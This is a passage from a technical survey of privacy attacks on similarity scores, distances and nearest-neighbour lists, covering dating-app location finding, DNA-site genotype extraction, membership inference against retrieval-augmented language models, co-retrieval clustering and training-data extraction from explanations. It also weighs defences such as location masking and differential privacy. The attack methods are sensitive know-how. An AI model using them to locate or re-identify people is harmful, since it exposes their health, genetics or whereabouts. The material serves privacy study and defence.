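| Rahimi and colleagues, 2025 | Score | 512 or 513 | Yes |
| Rahimi and colleagues, 2026 | Score | about 50 | Yes |
| Rahimi and colleagues, 2026 | Accept or reject | about 2,000 | Yes |

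The attacks are not equally successful, so the query counts show only how much access each one needs. In most of these tests the attacker already had an account name but not the face. If the record has no name, an attacker who recovers a recognisable face may still find the name by comparing the face with photographs online.

### Dating apps that showed distances

The same kind of attack has worked on live services, where it recovers two coordinates instead of 512 numbers. Dating apps show how far away other users are, so a user who gives the app three false locations gets three distances to the same person.

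In 2013, the dating app Tinder sent its users' phones these distances to many decimal places, although the app displayed whole miles. Max Veytsman of the security firm Include Security used the precise distances to locate any Tinder user to within about 30 metres. Tinder fixed the fault before the firm published its account in February 2014. Grindr, an app for gay men, faced similar reports that year and hid distances by default in countries such as Russia and Egypt, where being located could put users in danger.

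Rounding distances does not always hide a person's location. In 2021 the software engineer Robert Heaton showed that an attacker could locate users of the dating app Bumble, even though it sent distances only in whole miles. The attacker falsifies their own location and moves it step by step until the displayed distance changes, say from three miles to four, which reveals the exact distance at that point. An attacker can search for the boundary between acceptance and rejection in a face-recognition system in the same way. Bumble fixed the fault within days and paid Heaton a $2,000 reward.

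The better remedy is to round each user's location before calculating any distance. An attacker who repeats Heaton's procedure then finds only the centre of a grid square. But in 2024, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found that six of the 15 dating apps they examined, including Bumble and Grindr, still let someone find a user's nearly exact location. Several of the companies then reduced the precision of their coordinates.

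### DNA-matching sites

Genealogy sites such as GEDmatch let people search for relatives by uploading their DNA data. They treat the uploaded genome as the query, compare it with everyone else's, and report matching stretches of DNA. Such a match can be enough to identify someone. In 2018, police in California uploaded DNA data from old crime scenes to GEDmatch, found distant relatives of the murderer, and worked through their family trees to a suspect, Joseph DeAngelo, who later pleaded guilty.

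Two research groups showed that match results from genealogical databases also reveal other users' DNA. In *Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases* (2020), Edge and Coop considered an attacker who uploads many genomes, for example from public research collections. Wherever a user matches one of them, the attacker can read that stretch of the user's DNA from the uploaded copy. About 900 genomes could reveal at least one of the two inherited variants across up to 82% of the genome of a typical person of European ancestry. On sites that use a simpler matching method, about 100 artificial genomes could reveal enough for the attacker to infer most of the rest of a user's genome statistically.

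Ney, Ceze and Kohno needed even fewer uploads on GEDmatch in *Genotype Extraction and False Relative Attacks* (2020), because the site also displayed a detailed picture of where two genomes matched. By comparing 20 specially designed files with a target, they recovered about 92% of its genetic markers with about 98% accuracy. They used test profiles they had uploaded themselves. Both groups warned the companies before publishing, and GEDmatch said it was working on the problems.

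A DNA site reveals more per query than a face-matching service because it reports where the match lies as well as how strong it is. Edge and Coop's proposed remedies include reporting only long matches, withholding their positions, and accepting only files that carry a testing company's digital signature. A signature would stop an attacker from uploading invented genomes, but face and text services have no comparable way to tell a genuine query from an artificial one.

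### Is a particular record in the collection?

Membership inference takes the least effort of these attacks. The attacker sends the service a text and looks at the highest score. If the collection contains exactly that text, the score is 1, apart from rounding, and almost any other text scores lower. The attacker doesn't need the encoder, because the service embeds the query. Many systems split long documents into passages before embedding them, so a whole document or a passage cut at a different place scores below 1 even when the collection contains the text. In those cases, the attacker has to judge whether the score is higher than a merely similar text would get.

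An attacker whose photograph or note differs from the stored one will find it harder to tell whether a person is in a collection. In a large collection, a few other people's records will pass all but the strictest threshold, so a match is weak evidence that the person is there. A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more of the people who are in the collection.

Repeating a query can reveal when someone's record was added to a database. If a hospital's search returns no close match for a patient on Monday and a very close one on Tuesday, the hospital probably added the patient's record in between, perhaps when the patient was admitted.

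Other attacks need only the system's written answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from retrieved passages, and the user may never see a score. In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2025), Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen include a passage in the question and ask whether it appears in the model's context. If the passage is in the collection, the search retrieves it, and the model often answers correctly.

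An operator can block questions that look like this, so *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly 30 ordinary questions that the target document answers and that a model would struggle to answer without it. If most of the answers are right, the document is probably in the collection. Testing one document costs less than two cents. The method works less well if the model can already answer the questions from its training, which may be true for a famous person but rarely for a private patient.

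Withholding scores therefore stops the first kind of attack but not the second. The operator can still use the scores to detect membership inference without showing them to anyone. Razeghi and Rahimi mention work that does this with the similarity scores the system already calculates, for example by flagging a query that is suspiciously close to one stored passage.

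## What leaks when only the nearest neighbours are returned?

A service that returns the closest records without their scores still reveals which records are closer to the query than others. If a search over 1,000 patients returns ten, each of the ten is closer to the query than each of the other 990, which gives 9,900 comparisons. Listing the ten in order adds 45 more. Each comparison rules out part of the space in which an unknown record could lie, even though it doesn't give a distance.

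In the earlier example with five ages, suppose an attacker knows that A is 25 and B is 95, and wants the age of E, who is 32. E is closer to A than to B, so E is under 60, the midpoint. E is also closer to B than A is, so E is over 25. If the attacker also knows that D is 60, then E is closer to A than to D, and the upper limit falls to 42.5. With exact distances, the attacker could have calculated that E is 32.

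Comparisons alone can't reveal the scale. Doubling every distance leaves the order unchanged, so a neighbour list looks the same whether the neighbours live ten metres or ten kilometres apart. Known records, such as A and B here, supply the scale.

### Locating people from comparisons

A data holder can distort the numbers in a distance table but keep their order, so that nearest-neighbour methods still give the same results. Kaplan, Gürsoy and colleagues (2020) attacked such tables in *Known sample attacks on relation preserving data transformations*. They report that an attacker with four to ten known records can retrieve unknown ones with more than 95% precision, and that adding noise lowers precision by only about ten points.

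The details are in an earlier doctoral thesis, Kaplan (2017), *Privacy Risks of Spatio-Temporal Data Transformations*, which applies the attack to points on a map. For every two known records A and B, the attacker makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Where the target must be if it is true |
|---|---|
| The target is closer to A than B is | Inside the circle around A that passes through B |
| The target is closer to B than A is | Inside the circle around B that passes through A |
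| The target is closer to A than to B | On A's side of the line halfway between them |

If a comparison is false, the target is outside the circle or on the other side of the line. The attack divides the map into squares of 100 by 100 metres and deletes those that contradict a comparison. Each pair of known records gives three comparisons, so four records, which form six pairs, give 18 comparisons, and ten records give 135.

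Kaplan tested this on the positions of 200 vehicles in Istanbul and on New York check-ins from Gowalla, a social network. Two known records ruled out 69% of the Istanbul map and 76% of the New York map. Four or more known records ruled out over 96% of both maps.

"Precision" here means the share of the map that the attack rules out, not the share of people it finds. The Istanbul map covered about 11,000 square kilometres, so the remaining 4% is still 440 square kilometres. In New York, 4% is about 96 square kilometres. An attacker who knows four records may therefore still have a large part of a city to search, although that area shrinks as the attacker learns more records.

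Without noise, the remaining area always contains the target, but noise makes some comparisons wrong, and a single wrong one could delete the square that contains the target. Kaplan therefore deleted a square only if a large enough share of the pairs ruled it out. When the noise averaged 16% of the distances, the share of the map ruled out fell by ten percentage points in Istanbul and eight in New York. These figures understate the protection that noise gives, because they count only the targets that were still inside the remaining area. The attack lost more targets as the number of known records grew, because each additional pair could wrongly rule out the target's square. On the New York data, an attacker who wanted to be right 85% of the time could use at most four known records, and would rule out between 73% and 88% of the map.

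### From maps to embeddings

A search service that returns only the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,000 gives this attacker much less information. The attacker can compare A's distance to B with A's distance to the target only if B or the target appears in A's list.

An embedding also has far more numbers than a map position. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so at best it halves the remaining possibilities. Finding one number to within a thousandth of its range takes about ten comparisons, which means 20 for a point on a map and 7,680 for an embedding of 768 numbers. Even if only about 50 directions matter, as in the attacks on face embeddings, the attacker needs about 500 comparisons, and ten known records supply 135.

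Someone who can send queries can collect more. Suppose the attacker has the encoder and knows a stored record with embedding *g* that lies near the target's embedding *f*. The attacker changes the query *q* little by little until *g* takes the target's place in the list. At that point the two are equally similar to the query, so

q·f = q·g.

The right side is known, so this is a linear equation in the numbers of *f*, like the one a score would give. Finding each such point by repeatedly halving the gap takes about 20 queries, as it did against systems that only accept or reject a face. So in principle, withholding scores multiplies the number of queries by about 20 but doesn't prevent recovery, as long as the attacker has the encoder and enough known records near the target.

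Rankings that are not based on distance can also reveal private information. Suhail's *Privacy Risks of Ranked Data Publication* (2018) considers eight hospitals that keep four quality ratings private and publish only their overall order. An attacker who knew the ratings of three hospitals estimated those of a fourth with errors of 0.5, 5.1, 0.3 and 2.7 points. The ratings mostly rise and fall together, which helps the attacker. Copying the ratings of the known hospital ranked just below would have given errors of 6.2, 7.2, 2.3 and 1.5 points.

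### Recovering values in one dimension

*Data Recovery on Encrypted Databases With k-Nearest Neighbor Query Leakage* (Kornaropoulos, Papamanthou and Tamassia, 2019) examines how much a server operator can learn from neighbour lists without knowing any records beforehand. The database holds one encrypted number per record. The operator can't read the numbers or the queries, but sees which *k* records each query returns.

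If the lists are unordered, nobody can recover the values exactly, however much computing power they have. Put the five ages in order, 4, 25, 32, 60 and 95, and suppose that every query returns the two closest. The answer changes only when the query passes the midpoint between two ages that are two places apart:

| Query | Two closest ages |
|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 4 and 25 |
| 18 to 42.5 | 25 and 32 |
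| 42.5 to 63.5 | 32 and 60 |
| 63.5 to 100 | 60 and 95 |

Changing 4, 32 and 95 to 5, 31 and 96 leaves all three midpoints where they were. Every query therefore returns the same people as before, and no one can tell the two databases apart, however many queries they make.

An attacker can still estimate the ages closely. If the queries are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the first answer comes up 18% of the time, the second 24.5%, and so on. By counting answers, the operator can estimate the midpoints and work out which ages are compatible with them. Ordered lists change at more points, which reduces the possible error. Exact recovery is then possible, but only with side information that Kornaropoulos and colleagues consider unrealistic, such as the precise length of every interval.

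The approximate versions were tested on the recorded movements of Malte Spitz, a German politician. A single winding line laid over the map reduced each position to a point in one dimension. The average error was between 0.003% and 2.9% of the line's length. With ordered lists, a thousand queries were enough for the larger error. Unordered lists required tens to hundreds of millions of queries.

The attack assumes that queries are evenly spread, which is unlikely in a hospital, where doctors search for the kinds of patients they treat. It also relies on records having a single order from lowest to highest, which embeddings lack. Markatou and Tamassia have since extended related attacks to several dimensions, but for range queries, which return every record between given limits. Embedding searches don't set such limits.

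### Grouping records that appear together

In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore aim only to identify each record's category, such as its medical specialty, in their attack on embedding search, called SAGE. The attacker runs the server that holds a hospital's encrypted records and embeddings. The attacker never sends a query and sees only which record numbers each search returns, without scores or order.

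The attack relies on similar records tending to appear in the same results. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five searches over seven records return {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. The attacker draws a co-retrieval graph, in which an edge joins two records that have appeared together at least once. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard similarity, the number of searches that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one of them. Records 1 and 2 appeared together twice, and three searches returned at least one of them, so their weight is 2/3. Doing this for every pair gives:

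| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | – | 1/2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

Dividing by the number of searches that returned either record keeps a record that turns up everywhere from looking similar to all the others.

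The next step, spectral grouping, uses this table's eigenvectors to find clusters. The attack first rescales the weights so that well-connected records don't dominate. The first eigenvector then has the same value for every record, so it can't separate them. The second gives records 1 to 7 the values 1.00, 0.97, 1.00, 0.36, −1.03, −1.03 and −1.21, with records 1 to 3 at one end and 5 to 7 at the other. Record 4 is between them but closer to the first group, because it appeared twice with records from that group and once with records from the other. When there are more categories, the attack uses more eigenvectors and then applies a standard clustering method.

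The attacker now has the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, but cannot tell from the lists which is cardiology and which is dermatology. Zhang and colleagues consider two kinds of outside knowledge that could reveal this.

One is the share of records in each category, which an attacker might estimate from public health statistics. If cardiology is more common, the larger group is probably cardiology. With many groups, the attack names them so that their sizes match the expected shares as closely as possible. It then moves records between groups to bring the totals closer to those shares. The attack is guaranteed to find the right names only if the smallest gap between two categories' shares is more than twice the combined error in the group sizes and the estimates. For example, if two categories make up 5.0% and 4.5% of the records, the combined error must be below a quarter of a percentage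 point.

The attack also uses a small number of records whose category the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows that record 2 is a cardiology case and record 6 is a dermatology case, the attack spreads these labels along the edges of the graph, more strongly where the weights are higher. It combines the result with a vote among the known records in each group.

Either way, the attacker can also guess what a search was about from the categories of the records it returned. The fifth search returned record 4 from cardiology and records 5 and 6 from dermatology, so it was probably about skin disease.

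### How well the grouping attack worked

Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on news articles (AG News), questions from Yahoo Answers, medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and small photographs (CIFAR-100). The attacker watched 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each. The table shows the percentage of records that each method put in the right category, counting only records that appeared in at least one result:

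| | AG News | Yahoo Answers | MedMCQA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 4 | 10 | 21 | 100 |
| Always guessing the commonest category | 45.1 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| SAGE, knowing only the shares | 66.9 | 36.1 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Copying the label of the best-connected known record | 79.8 | 57.1 | 40.1 | 27.5 |
| SAGE, knowing 1% of the labels | 84.3 | 64.9 | 47.0 | 27.8 |

With only the category shares, the attack did worse on two of the four collections than always guessing the most common category. The groups it formed were reasonable. On CIFAR-100, naming them as well as possible would have put 33.8% of the records in the right category, but the attack gave them the wrong names and got only 1.9% right. Its best result, on AG News, is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 18 points over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues had also sampled the news articles so that the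 most common category was about twice as large as the next, which makes group sizes easier to match. MedMCQA kept its natural proportions, and the attack failed on it.

Known labels helped far more. Copying the label of the best-connected known record came within eight points of SAGE on every collection, so most of the information is in the lists and takes little skill to extract. But 1% of MedMCQA is 1,000 records, more than most outsiders would know. With 100 known records (0.1%), accuracy on that collection was 35.7%.

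The attack also works when the results are inaccurate. In another test, a form of encryption that adds random errors changed about a quarter to a third of the records in each result, but SAGE's score with known labels fell by less than one point. Replacing record numbers with fixed pseudonyms doesn't help either, because the same pseudonyms still appear together.

SAGE infers a record's category but never whose record it is. A server operator who already knows that record 4 is Anna's may learn that she is a heart patient, which is attribute disclosure, but an operator who doesn't know whose record it is learns only that some patient has heart disease. None of the four collections contained personal records, and a diagnosis group is usually much broader than the facts that would identify someone.

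To attach names, an attacker would need to make a second graph from the neighbour lists of named people and match the two graphs, as Kroll's attacker matches distances. Huang and colleagues' theorem on yes-or-no entries suggests that this could work in principle, but their entries all depend on one threshold, whereas each record's list of ten neighbours has its own cut-off.

### How many bits a rank reveals

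Sometimes the list of neighbours contains names. Searching a collection of named voices with an anonymous recording gives a ranking of candidates, in which the right person may rank fourth or 400th. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Vali and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such a ranking reveals even when the first name is usually wrong.

Before the search, each of *N* people is equally likely to be the speaker, with a probability of 1/N. Let p_k be the share of past searches in which the right person came in place *k*. After the search, the person in place *k* has a probability of p_k, and the disclosure in bits is

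log₂(p_k / (1/N)) = log₂(N · p_k).

One bit means the person has become twice as likely to be the speaker, and two bits mean four times as likely. A negative number means the person has become less likely.

Bäckström and colleagues tested a speaker-recognition encoder on 1,251 people. The right person came first in 96.74% of searches, so the disclosure for the top name is log₂(1,251 × 0.9674) = 10.24 bits, close to the log₂ 1,251 = 10.29 bits that would identify someone with certainty.

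They also compared people by voice pitch alone, using recordings of 11,696 speakers. The right person came first only 0.38% of the time, so an attacker who accepted the top name would nearly always be wrong. But 11,696 × 0.0038 is about 44, so the top-ranked person is 44 times as likely to be the speaker as before the comparison, which amounts to about 5.5 bits of disclosure. Comparing the speakers' choice of words gave 6.1 bits for the top name. If pitch and wording were independent, the bits would add, so a person who came first in both rankings would have 11.6 of the 13.5 bits needed for certainty and a roughly one in four chance of being the speaker.

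The average disclosure over all the positions where the right person might appear was much lower, at 1 bit for pitch and 0.7 bits for wording. But for every feature they tested, Bäckström and colleagues found a few speakers who were almost perfectly identifiable.

The same calculation works for an unordered list. In NIST's 2025 test, the 50 recordings closest to a voice altered by VOXLET included the right speaker 45.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% by chance. Appearing in that list roughly doubles the chance that a speaker is the right one, which is about one bit of information.

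### Explanations that show training records

Some tools explain a model's prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. The output resembles a neighbour list, though the most influential records need not be the closest. For example, a bank's system might explain a rejected loan by showing the records of three past applicants. This reveals with certainty that those records are in the training data, whereas other forms of membership inference give only a probability.

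Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that training records often appear in the explanations of their own predictions. Someone who submits Anna's record and gets it back knows that she was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues then tried to recover the whole training set. Random queries recovered little of it, because a few unusual records, often mislabelled ones, influence predictions almost everywhere and are returned repeatedly. Their method instead looks for queries on which the records already found have little influence, so that each answer returns new ones. This recovered almost the entire data set when the records had many attributes.

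For records with few attributes, they recovered large parts of the data by submitting each record revealed in an explanation as the next query. The same procedure could work on a similar-patient search that displays the patients' records. An employee who opens one case, searches for its neighbours and then searches for theirs could copy much of the collection without knowing anyone in it at the start.

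People from minorities were at higher risk of exposure, because unusual records have more influence on a model. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Shokri and colleagues tested these explanations on logistic regression, a simple kind of model, so the results may not transfer to large neural networks. The same review describes later membership attacks, including one by Cohen and Giryes that uses self-influence, the effect of a record on the model's prediction for that record. But *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) notes that calculating self-influence requires privileged access to the model and its training information, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

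### Recommendation lists that change

Online shops publish lists of related products, such as "customers who bought this also bought". These lists name no customers and combine the purchases of thousands of people, but in *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues inferred individual purchases by watching how the lists changed.

The attacker needs to know some of the target's purchases, for example from public reviews. Suppose Ben has reviewed five obscure books. The attacker checks the related-items lists for all five every day. If a book about bankruptcy appears or moves up in four of the lists at once, the most likely explanation is that someone who owns those books has just bought it, and few people besides Ben own them all. The timing of the changes also reveals roughly when the book was bought. The attack works best on people with unusual tastes, because thousands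 of customers influence the list for a bestseller.

Attackers can improve their accuracy by making fewer guesses. On the book site LibraryThing, the method produced 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or six at 90%. On Hunch, which published a full table of how strongly its items were related, it recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without a mistake. Calandrino and colleagues also built a recommender similar to Amazon's and ran it on Netflix's film ratings. At 90% accuracy, the attack found 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users. Most transactions stayed hidden, but six reliable guesses about a person's reading can be enough to reveal an illness or a political view.

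They also describe an attack on systems that recommend whatever a user's nearest neighbours have bought. The attacker opens several fake accounts and gives each one the purchases that Ben is known to have made. Each account's nearest neighbours are then the other fake accounts and, with luck, Ben. If the system recommends an item that the attacker didn't enter, it probably comes from Ben's private history.

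## How can distances and scores be released with less risk?

A data holder can make distances less accurate, release fewer of them, or limit who sees them. Statistical agencies have long made distances on maps less accurate, usually by changing the locations before anyone calculates the distances.

### Moving the homes

The simplest method moves every home's recorded location by a random amount, but some homes barely move. Donut masking avoids this by moving each home to a random point in a ring around it. The ring is larger where fewer people live, so that at least *k* people could be the respondent. According to Kroll and Schnell, donut masking preserves disease clusters better than replacing addresses with districts, and almost as well as unrestricted random shifts. Another method uses linear programming to move each home as little as possible for a chosen level of risk.

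Donut masking bases its estimate of re-identification risk on how many other people live nearby. Kroll's attack uses the distances to other respondents, so having many neighbours gives less protection than that estimate implies. The attack still worked with errors of several kilometres.

A holder could instead add a separate random error to each distance, but an attacker can remove most of the error by finding the map that best fits all the distances. As a rule of thumb, the share of the errors' variance that remains is the number of unknowns divided by the number of measurements. For 1,000 homes, that is 2,000 coordinates divided by 499,500 distances, or 0.4%. An error of ten kilometres in each distance then shrinks to about 600 metres. Shifting the homes avoids this weakness because every distance from a home contains the same shift, so averaging can't remove it.

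### Keeping only the short distances accurate

Kroll and Schnell designed a method for research on local effects, such as infections among neighbours, where long distances matter less. It is a variant of Lipschitz embedding and works in three steps:

1. Draw several sets of random reference points on the map, for example 20 sets of 30 points. Keep them secret.
2. For each home *p* and each set *i*, find the distance f_i(p) from the home to the nearest point in the set.
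3. For each pair of homes, publish the largest difference between these numbers, max_i |f_i(p) − f_i(q)|.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla live at kilometres 20, 30 and 220 of a straight road. The first set has points at kilometres 50 and 190, and the second at 0 and 110:

| | Nearest point in set 1 | Nearest point in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (km 20) | 30 km away | 20 km away |
| Ben (km 30) | 20 km away | 30 km away |
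| Carla (km 220) | 30 km away | 110 km away |

The published distance between Anna and Ben is 10 kilometres, which is correct, but the one between Anna and Carla is 90 kilometres instead of 200. Neighbours usually share a nearest reference point, so the difference between their numbers reflects how far apart they live. People who live far apart have different nearest points, so their numbers are almost unrelated.

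A published distance is never longer than the true one. Anna is at least as close to her own nearest reference point as she is to Ben's. Her distance to Ben's point is at most his distance to it plus the distance between their homes. Using more reference sets makes the published distances more accurate, while putting more points in each set makes them less accurate. In a test with 400 English hospitals, most kept the same nearest neighbour, except when there were only five sets.

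The holder also needs to know how well the method resists an attack. Kroll and Schnell assumed that the attacker knows the number of sets and points but not where the points are. For each pair of named people, the attacker draws new reference points many times, masks the known distance with them, and records the range of results. Two matches are compatible if the published distance falls within that range. The attacker then uses Kroll's search for the largest clique.

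In the linkage tests described earlier, using 20 sets of 30 points almost stopped the attack on the simulated German records, but about a quarter of the matches for the English hospitals were still correct. Kroll and Schnell accept a risk of 25%, which is stricter than the one-in-three risk implied by the German census's aim of groups of three.

I would put less weight on the German result than Kroll and Schnell do. They stopped each search after 20 million steps and used the largest clique found by then, so a better program might have found a larger one. Their simulated attacker also drew new reference points for every pair of people, although the data holder uses the same points for the whole table. Someone with several known records could try to work out where those points are. An attacker could also estimate long distances by adding up short, accurate ones from neighbour to neighbour.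 Kroll and Schnell describe their attack as the only known one on distance tables, although Turgay and colleagues had published one in 2008.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A masking method that defeats one attack may fail against the next. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, including one who knows every record but one. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections *E* and *E′* that differ in one record and any set *T* of possible outputs,

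Pr[M(E) in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(E′) in T] + δ.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except Anna's and thinks there is a 50% chance that she has depression. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the output can raise the probability the attacker gives to the right answer from 50% to at most 73%. In general, when δ is 0, the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. A δ above 0, such as 0.00001, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

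The guarantee also covers anything someone later calculates from the output. But it applies to each record rather than each person, so if a patient has five embeddings in a collection, the limit for that patient rises to 5ε.

How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the output that replacing one record can cause. For an output with many numbers, Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Razeghi and Rahimi add normally distributed noise to every number, with standard deviation

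σ = Δ · √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

### Noise for one query

If a service compares one query with every stored record, replacing Anna's record changes only her score. The score lies between −1 and 1, so it can move by at most 2, and Δ is 2. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001,

σ = 2 · √(2 ln 200,000) = 2 × 4.94 ≈ 9.9.

This noise is far larger than any score. A perfect match with a score of 1 would rank above a stranger with a score of 0 only 53% of the time. A more exact formula lowers the noise's standard deviation to about 7.5, which makes little difference.

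*ScoreShield*, the method of Razeghi and Rahimi, adds this noise and then moves any score above 1 or below −1 back to the limit. They tested it on face recognition with δ = 0.0001. In one test, the system had to say whether two photographs showed the same person, and guessing would be right half the time. In another, they set the threshold so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass, and counted how many true matches still passed. These are the results for one of the two encoders in the table:

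| ε | Largest factor by which the attacker's odds can rise | Same person or not: correct (%) | True matches accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| 100 | 10⁴³ | 92.1 | 89.9 |
| 70 | 10³⁰ | 86.7 | 78.6 |
| 35 | 10¹⁵ | 71.5 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 500 million | 61.7 | 0 |

At ε = 20, the noise raised so many strangers' scores to 1 that no threshold could reject strangers at the required rate.

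Face recognition therefore remains usable only at an ε of about 70 to 100, where the privacy guarantee is practically worthless. It would not prevent an attacker who began with odds of one in eight billion from becoming almost certain. The noise may still hinder particular attacks, but differential privacy does not guarantee that it will.

The formula also fails at these values. Razeghi and Rahimi state it for every ε, but it is valid only when ε is fairly small. For ε = 100 and δ = 0.0001, it gives a noise standard deviation of 0.09, while the exact calculation, which they use in some of their tests, requires about 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the true ε is above 300.

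Noisy scores also worked poorly for retrieving text for a language model. The test questions required information from several Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters answered 40.2% correctly without any retrieved text and 60.9% with ordinary retrieval. With noisy scores at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it answered 39.7% correctly, so retrieval no longer helped. A smaller Gemma model did about seven points worse than with no retrieval, probably because nearly random passages misled it. At ε = 10, Razeghi and Rahimi's best reported result was 0.6 points better than no retrieval, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary retrieval.

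Even in these results, the noise protects only the scores. The passages came from Wikipedia, which is public, so they needed no protection. But a hospital that used noisy scores to choose patients' notes and then displayed the notes would still reveal their contents.

### Noise for a whole similarity matrix

In a matrix of 1,000 records, replacing Anna's record can change her similarity to each of the other 999 people. Each score appears in both her row and her column, so 1,998 numbers can change by up to 2 each. The sensitivity is √(1,998 × 4), or about 89, and the noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 has a standard deviation of about 440.

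With *n* records, the squared sensitivity is 8(*n* − 1), so the noise variance grows in proportion to *n*. Because the matrix has *n*² entries, the total squared error grows in proportion to *n*³.

Razeghi and Rahimi reduce this error by using three publicly known properties of a similarity matrix: its diagonal contains only 1s, its other entries lie between −1 and 1, and it has no negative eigenvalues. Noise destroys all three properties, so their method, which builds on earlier work by Cohen-Addad and colleagues, replaces the noisy matrix with the closest one that has them. This step uses only the noisy matrix, so the privacy guarantee still holds. They prove that the total squared error then grows only in proportion to n².

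Finding the closest valid matrix is slow, so in practice they use an approximation:

1. Replace the negative eigenvalues with 0.
2. Separately, set the diagonal of the noisy matrix to 1 and cut off its other entries at −1 and 1.
3. Average the two results and repeat until the matrix hardly changes.

The approximation leads to a valid matrix but not necessarily the closest one, so the proof about the error doesn't cover it.

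Even with the improvement from n³ to n², the error bound may be too weak to show that the released matrix is useful. A holder could publish a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, which contains no information about anyone. Its total squared error would be less than n², because every true score is between −1 and 1. To show that a release is useful, the bound must therefore be much smaller than n², which requires a large enough ε.

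Razeghi and Rahimi tested the matrices on images, sentences and film recommendations. For the recommendations, they calculated how similar 943 users' ratings were to one another and used the similarities to predict ratings they had held back. At the same ε, the corrected matrix gave better predictions than the noisy matrix without the correction. When ε was very small, the correction could not in general restore the original order of the similarities.

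These tests used a sensitivity of 2, but protecting a person among 943 users requires a sensitivity of 87, and therefore about 43 times as much noise. Razeghi and Rahimi acknowledge that the smaller value doesn't protect individuals against every possible change to their record. It covers only changes whose combined size across the matrix is at most 2, such as a change of 0.1 in one person's similarity to each of 200 others. If the person's similarity to all 942 others changes by 0.1, the combined size is 4.3. The tests therefore don't identify an ε at which a recommendation matrix protects each person and remains useful.

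### Publishing shortened embeddings

A holder could also shorten every embedding by multiplying it by the same random matrix. This Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform approximately preserves distances. With 200 numbers per record, a distance is typically off by about 5%. Without further protection, the transform is a poor defence because, like Liu and colleagues' random matrix, it preserves the shape of the data.

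Razeghi and Rahimi describe two ways to make the transform differentially private. One adds noise to the shortened embeddings, and the guarantee still holds for any distances calculated from them. But hiding the replacement of a whole embedding at ε = 1 again takes noise of about 9.9 in each entry, while a typical entry in a 200-entry embedding of length 1 is about 0.07. The other way adds no noise but requires the data to vary enough in every direction. Face embeddings evidently don't, since about 50 directions contain nearly all their variation.

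### One release or many queries

All of *ScoreShield*'s guarantees cover a single release, but a search service answers many queries, and the privacy losses add up. By the simplest calculation, 100 answers with ε = 10 each have a total ε of 1,000. Even under less pessimistic calculations, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries to keep the total ε fixed. For 1,000 queries at a total ε of 1, each score would need noise with a standard deviation of about 310.

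Without a limit on the total privacy loss across queries, an attacker can average the noise away. Suppose a face-matching service adds noise of 0.18 to each score, as ε = 100 requires. Rahimi and colleagues' attack, which needs about 50 exact scores, would recover an embedding with a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 to the true one. If the attacker repeats each query 100 times and the service draws new noise each time, the similarity rises to about 0.99. The service could return the same noisy score whenever it receives the same query, but an attacker could get around this by changing each photograph slightly.

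A more promising approach gives each record its own privacy budget. Razeghi and Rahimi describe a system that draws on a record's budget only when the record is relevant to a query, and leaves the record out of later answers once its budget is used up. Its developers report answering 100 queries with a total ε of 10. The approach suits collections in which each query concerns only a few records, but the records people search for most are the first to be left out.

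Alternatively, the holder can use the whole budget once to create an artificial collection with similar properties, then let people search it as often as they like. This could work for general questions about a disease, but not for a clinician who wants to find real patients similar to one they are treating.

### Who still sees the scores after encryption?

Homomorphic encryption hides the embeddings from the computer that compares them, but someone has to decrypt the result. What that person can learn depends on what the result contains.

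Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, describes a search across several hospitals. The hospitals create a joint key and each hold a share of it, so nobody can decrypt unless all of them cooperate. The user encrypts the query, and each hospital compares it with its own patients and returns encrypted scores. The hospitals then decrypt all the scores together, and the coordinator picks the highest. Narasimhan warns that this is "not private top-k retrieval", because the coordinator learns every patient's score, not only those in the final list.

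Encryption also doesn't protect a stored embedding from someone who is allowed to read the scores, as Rahimi and colleagues showed by attacking encrypted face embeddings. The same weakness affects other secrets, such as a laboratory's formula that multiplied four blood values by four weights and added a constant. Narasimhan recovered that formula with five encrypted queries.

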